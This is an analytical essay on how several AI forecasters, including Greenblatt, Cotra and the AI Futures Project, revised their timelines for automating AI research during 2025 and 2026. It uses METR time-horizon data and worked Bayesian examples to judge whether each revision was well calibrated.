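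In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that AI time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. But he suspected that o3 had caused a one-off jump, and he expected a doubling time of around 170 days over the next two years.

He then lengthened his timeline for the full automation of AI research, only to shorten it again eight months later.

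| Chance of full automation | Start of 2025 | August 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% | about 26% |
| By the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% | over 50% |

He lengthened his timeline in response to a year of faster progress, which can be rational even though it may seem odd. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster considers three possibilities for the year, then sees progress slightly above trend.

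| Possibility | Chance before | Chance of seeing this result | Chance after | Automation by 2029 | Automation by 2033 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very fast progress | 25% | 20% | 9% | 70% | 90% |
| Steady progress | 55% | 80% | 83% | 12% | 45% |
| Stall | 20% | 20% | 8% | 2% | 10% |

This forecaster's chance of automation by 2029 falls from about 25% to 17%, while the chance by 2033 falls only from 49% to 47%. The result makes both very fast progress and a stall less likely. The 2029 forecast depended mostly on very fast progress, but in the 2033 forecast the lower chance of a stall partly offsets the lower chance of very fast progress. Greenblatt gave much the same reasons for his revisions. He saw a reasonable case for raising his 2033 figure but thought the absence of unusually fast progress outweighed it.

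He based only part of his forecast on the time-horizon trend. He gave about a 25% chance that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which would require a doubling time of 96 days. His median estimate was that fully automating research engineering would take around two years after AI reached that level. He thought automating the rest of AI research would take roughly another 3 to 18 months.

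In the comments on the Redwood Research (2025) post, a reader asked Greenblatt whether he was reading too much into one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap rather than impressive. Greenblatt replied that most of his update came from the year's other evidence, and that GPT-5's release was just an occasion to write it up.

By April 2026 several models had exceeded Greenblatt's expectations. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes software projects on which AI, with little help, did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. These projects were easy to check, so the AI could write its own tests and keep improving its code until the code passed. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. He raised his estimate to 20 times and considered more than 100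 times plausible.

He also saw evidence against shorter timelines. AI still had poor judgement in many fields, and its judgement was improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. He therefore didn't assume that success on software tasks that were easy to check would extend to all of AI research.

METR's trend explains only a small part of the April revision. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader calculated that, on the latest trend, AI would reach an 80% time horizon of one month only about six months sooner than Greenblatt had projected in August, but his median date for full automation was now about two years earlier. Greenblatt answered that he now expected progress to be faster, AI to contribute more to building AI, and the time-horizon trend to bend upward sooner.

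His forecast for 2029 ended almost where it had started. By Augenblick and Rabin's rule that beliefs should on average move only as much as uncertainty shrinks, this is a possible sign of overreaction. Movement is the sum of the squared changes, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast:

movement = 0.10² + 0.11² ≈ 0.022

change in uncertainty = 0.26 × 0.74 − 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ +0.005

Greenblatt's forecast moved while his uncertainty rose slightly, but a careful forecaster's estimates will sometimes change this way by chance. He says his estimates aren't very stable when he reconsiders them.

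His expected doubling time of 170 days now looks too long, since METR reported about 3.6 months (110 days) in November 2026. The best horizon METR measured for that month, 27 hours, is a less clear test because the projection depends on which estimate for GPT-5 it starts from. A 170-day doubling time gives about 15 hours from the original estimate, well below 27, but about 24 from METR's later estimate of 3 hours 34 minutes.

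### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, on 14 January. The best 50% time horizon at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

Five weeks later METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14.5 hours, which it corrected to 12 in early March. Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours, if METR could make tasks hard enough to measure it.

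She said her first forecast had stayed close to the old trend because she relied on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year and raised the result only slightly. She didn't calculate what the faster trends implied.

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at end of 2026, starting from 5 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Cotra's rule of thumb | 6 months | 20 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
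| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

On a logarithmic scale, 24 hours is only about a quarter of the way from 20 to 43 hours. Cotra later wrote that, given how seriously she had taken the trend since 2024, her median should have been higher from the start. Her 80th percentile was also below what that trend implied. This looks like the acceleration neglect that Ostinelli and Luna describe. She may also have been cautious because she had overestimated nearly every benchmark in the 2025 survey, though she doesn't give this as a reason.

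The new measurement was a poor basis for a large revision. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Suppose a forecaster had expected Opus 4.6 to reach 7.5 hours, with a standard deviation of a factor of 1.5. The interval implies a standard deviation of roughly a factor of 1.9 for the measurement. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the measurement deserves a weight of:

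(ln 1.5)² / ((ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.9)²) ≈ 0.29

The forecaster's estimate should rise from 7.5 hours to about 8.6, well short of 12.

Cotra warned against taking the measurement literally and also relied on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, though only four on every attempt. AI had also written a C compiler, which would take a person many weeks or months. Starting at 12 hours in early February and doubling every 3.5 months gives about 100 hours, her figure, by the end of December.

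So far, the January forecast has been closer. With just over a month of the year left, METR's best measurement was 27 hours, three hours from the January median. Reaching 100 hours would take almost two more doublings, so the March revision was much too high on METR's published figures. METR used new tasks for the 27-hour measurement and tested public models, so it isn't a strict test of what Cotra was forecasting.

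Her forecast for the automation of AI research barely changed. In January she gave it a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026, and other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high. After Opus 4.6, she thought 10% was about right again. She still expected AI to need much better research judgement, but no longer saw a solid trend that ruled out automation that year.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

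The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded the group and wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland and others. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing the scenario. By the end of 2025 his dates were later still. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quotes him saying that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

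They then brought their dates forward in 2026. The later rows of the table use a harder milestone, so the table understates the change.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | around the end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo's |
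| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so capable that the company would choose AI alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

The group's December model used METR's results to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. Each forecaster chose the current doubling time and the time horizon an automated coder would have to reach. The model then projected how fast effective compute would grow, including the effect of AI helping with its own development.

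In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. New models had continued the fast trend of 2024, and METR's revised task set showed faster growth than the old one. The results were roughly on METR's recent trend but better than either forecaster had expected, so it was reasonable for them to move their dates earlier.

Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes 1.6 doublings from the forecast, or about six months if horizons double every four months. Opus 4.6 thus affected his forecast twice, through the trend and through this requirement. That is legitimate if he learned something about each from the model, but it risks counting the same good impression twice.

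The group also cited its estimate that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. The group had estimated that AI's effect on the speed of software research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The group replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

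In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. They wanted to rely less on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs and because the resulting dates are very sensitive to how sharply the trend bends upwards.

The method they preferred uses *uplift*, the number of times faster that AI makes programmers work. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20:

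log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives roughly May 2028. The other method uses revenue, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose all the inputs himself, and the group acknowledged that its members might have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

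### METR's report on Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls it the most important update about AI risk in the past couple of years. Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, according to an internal version of the ECI. METR thought AI was probably the main reason this pace was continuing. METR's published report leaves out most of the evidence it found most informative.

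Cotra argues that doubling the pace of AI progress through software alone requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Progress also depends on computing power, so software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because good ideas get harder to find, Cotra suggests about ten times today, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

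Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because of the report. METR had guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which matches the speed-up they attribute to AI. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. They now all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development.

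A result that surprising should change a forecast a great deal if it is accurate. But METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, the same calculation attributes a speed-up of only about 1.2 to AI. Lifland and colleagues' dates also depended on the method. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 using only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, while extending the staff's reported uplift gave mid-2028. They had not settled why their model had been wrong, which is a reason to treat its new dates with caution.

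Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should shorten but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought many of them were correcting an earlier failure to update, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving.

### Predictable updating

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had warned of this kind of delay three years earlier, in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He argued that people should be as worried now as they expect to be once they can see advanced AI up close. The essay is about danger rather than dates, but it relies on a rule that also applies to timelines, that a forecaster's expected update should be zero.

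A forecaster can still think a small rise in their estimate is likely, as long as a less likely but larger fall would balance it. Carlsmith calls it a common misconception that the direction of an update must be unpredictable.

Readers can check Greenblatt's first revision for this balance. A steady 2025 lowered his chance of automation by 2029 from 25% to 15%. If he had given a steady year a 75% chance and very fast progress a 25% chance, then very fast progress should have raised his forecast to 55%, because 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 55 = 25. If it would have raised his forecast only to 35%, his original 25% was too high. A forecaster can find such a mistake before any results arrive by writing down the possible revisions.

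In 2025, readers of METR's first time-horizon paper discussed how its trend should change people's forecasts. The trend put AI that can do month-long tasks about five years away. One reader argued that anyone who would have lengthened their timeline if the answer had been 20 years should shorten it on learning that it was about five. Another thought the direction of the change should depend on a person's earlier forecast. In that reader's view, Kokotajlo, who gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2027, should lower his estimate slightly, people at 20% to 25% should stay about the same, and people at 10% or less should probably raise theirs.

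Carlsmith also distinguishes accepting something in the abstract from feeling that it is real. He came to give less weight to his gut feeling, which was more sceptical about AI risk than his reasoning. A forecaster with the same problem might accept a trend but fail to act on it until a striking model appears. Kokotajlo's reaction to Opus 4.6 could be an example. But seeing a model at work can also provide new information, as when Greenblatt discovered that AI was much better at easily checked tasks than he had thought.

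Mowshowitz's complaint that people could have updated before November has some support. In April, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, and Kokotajlo's group estimated from the company's surveys that uplift minus 1 was doubling about every 3.5 months. With those figures, Kokotajlo's formula would have put the arrival of an automated coder in early 2027. He used lower figures because staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them and because other researchers he respected expected slower growth. Those were sensible reasons, and the group's published odds of less than 4% suggest that it did not foresee what METR would find.

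The public may change its mind about AI progress too easily. In an essay quoted by Lockwood, Amodei complains that every few months the public becomes convinced either that AI is "hitting a wall" or that a breakthrough will change everything, while AI's abilities keep rising smoothly. Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project also revised their forecasts in one direction and then the other within a year, but they gave specific reasons each time.

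These cases involve only a few people, who chose to study AI and to publish their revisions. Anthropic's founders also described their early views in hindsight, and they have a financial interest in AI. None of the cases shows what the person would have predicted without seeing the trend.

The forecasters also influence one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra works at METR, though she did not work on the Anthropic report. She thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help with her November article. Greenblatt wrote a policy plan with members of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months for uplift partly because Greenblatt and Lifland thought growth was slower than the surveys suggested.
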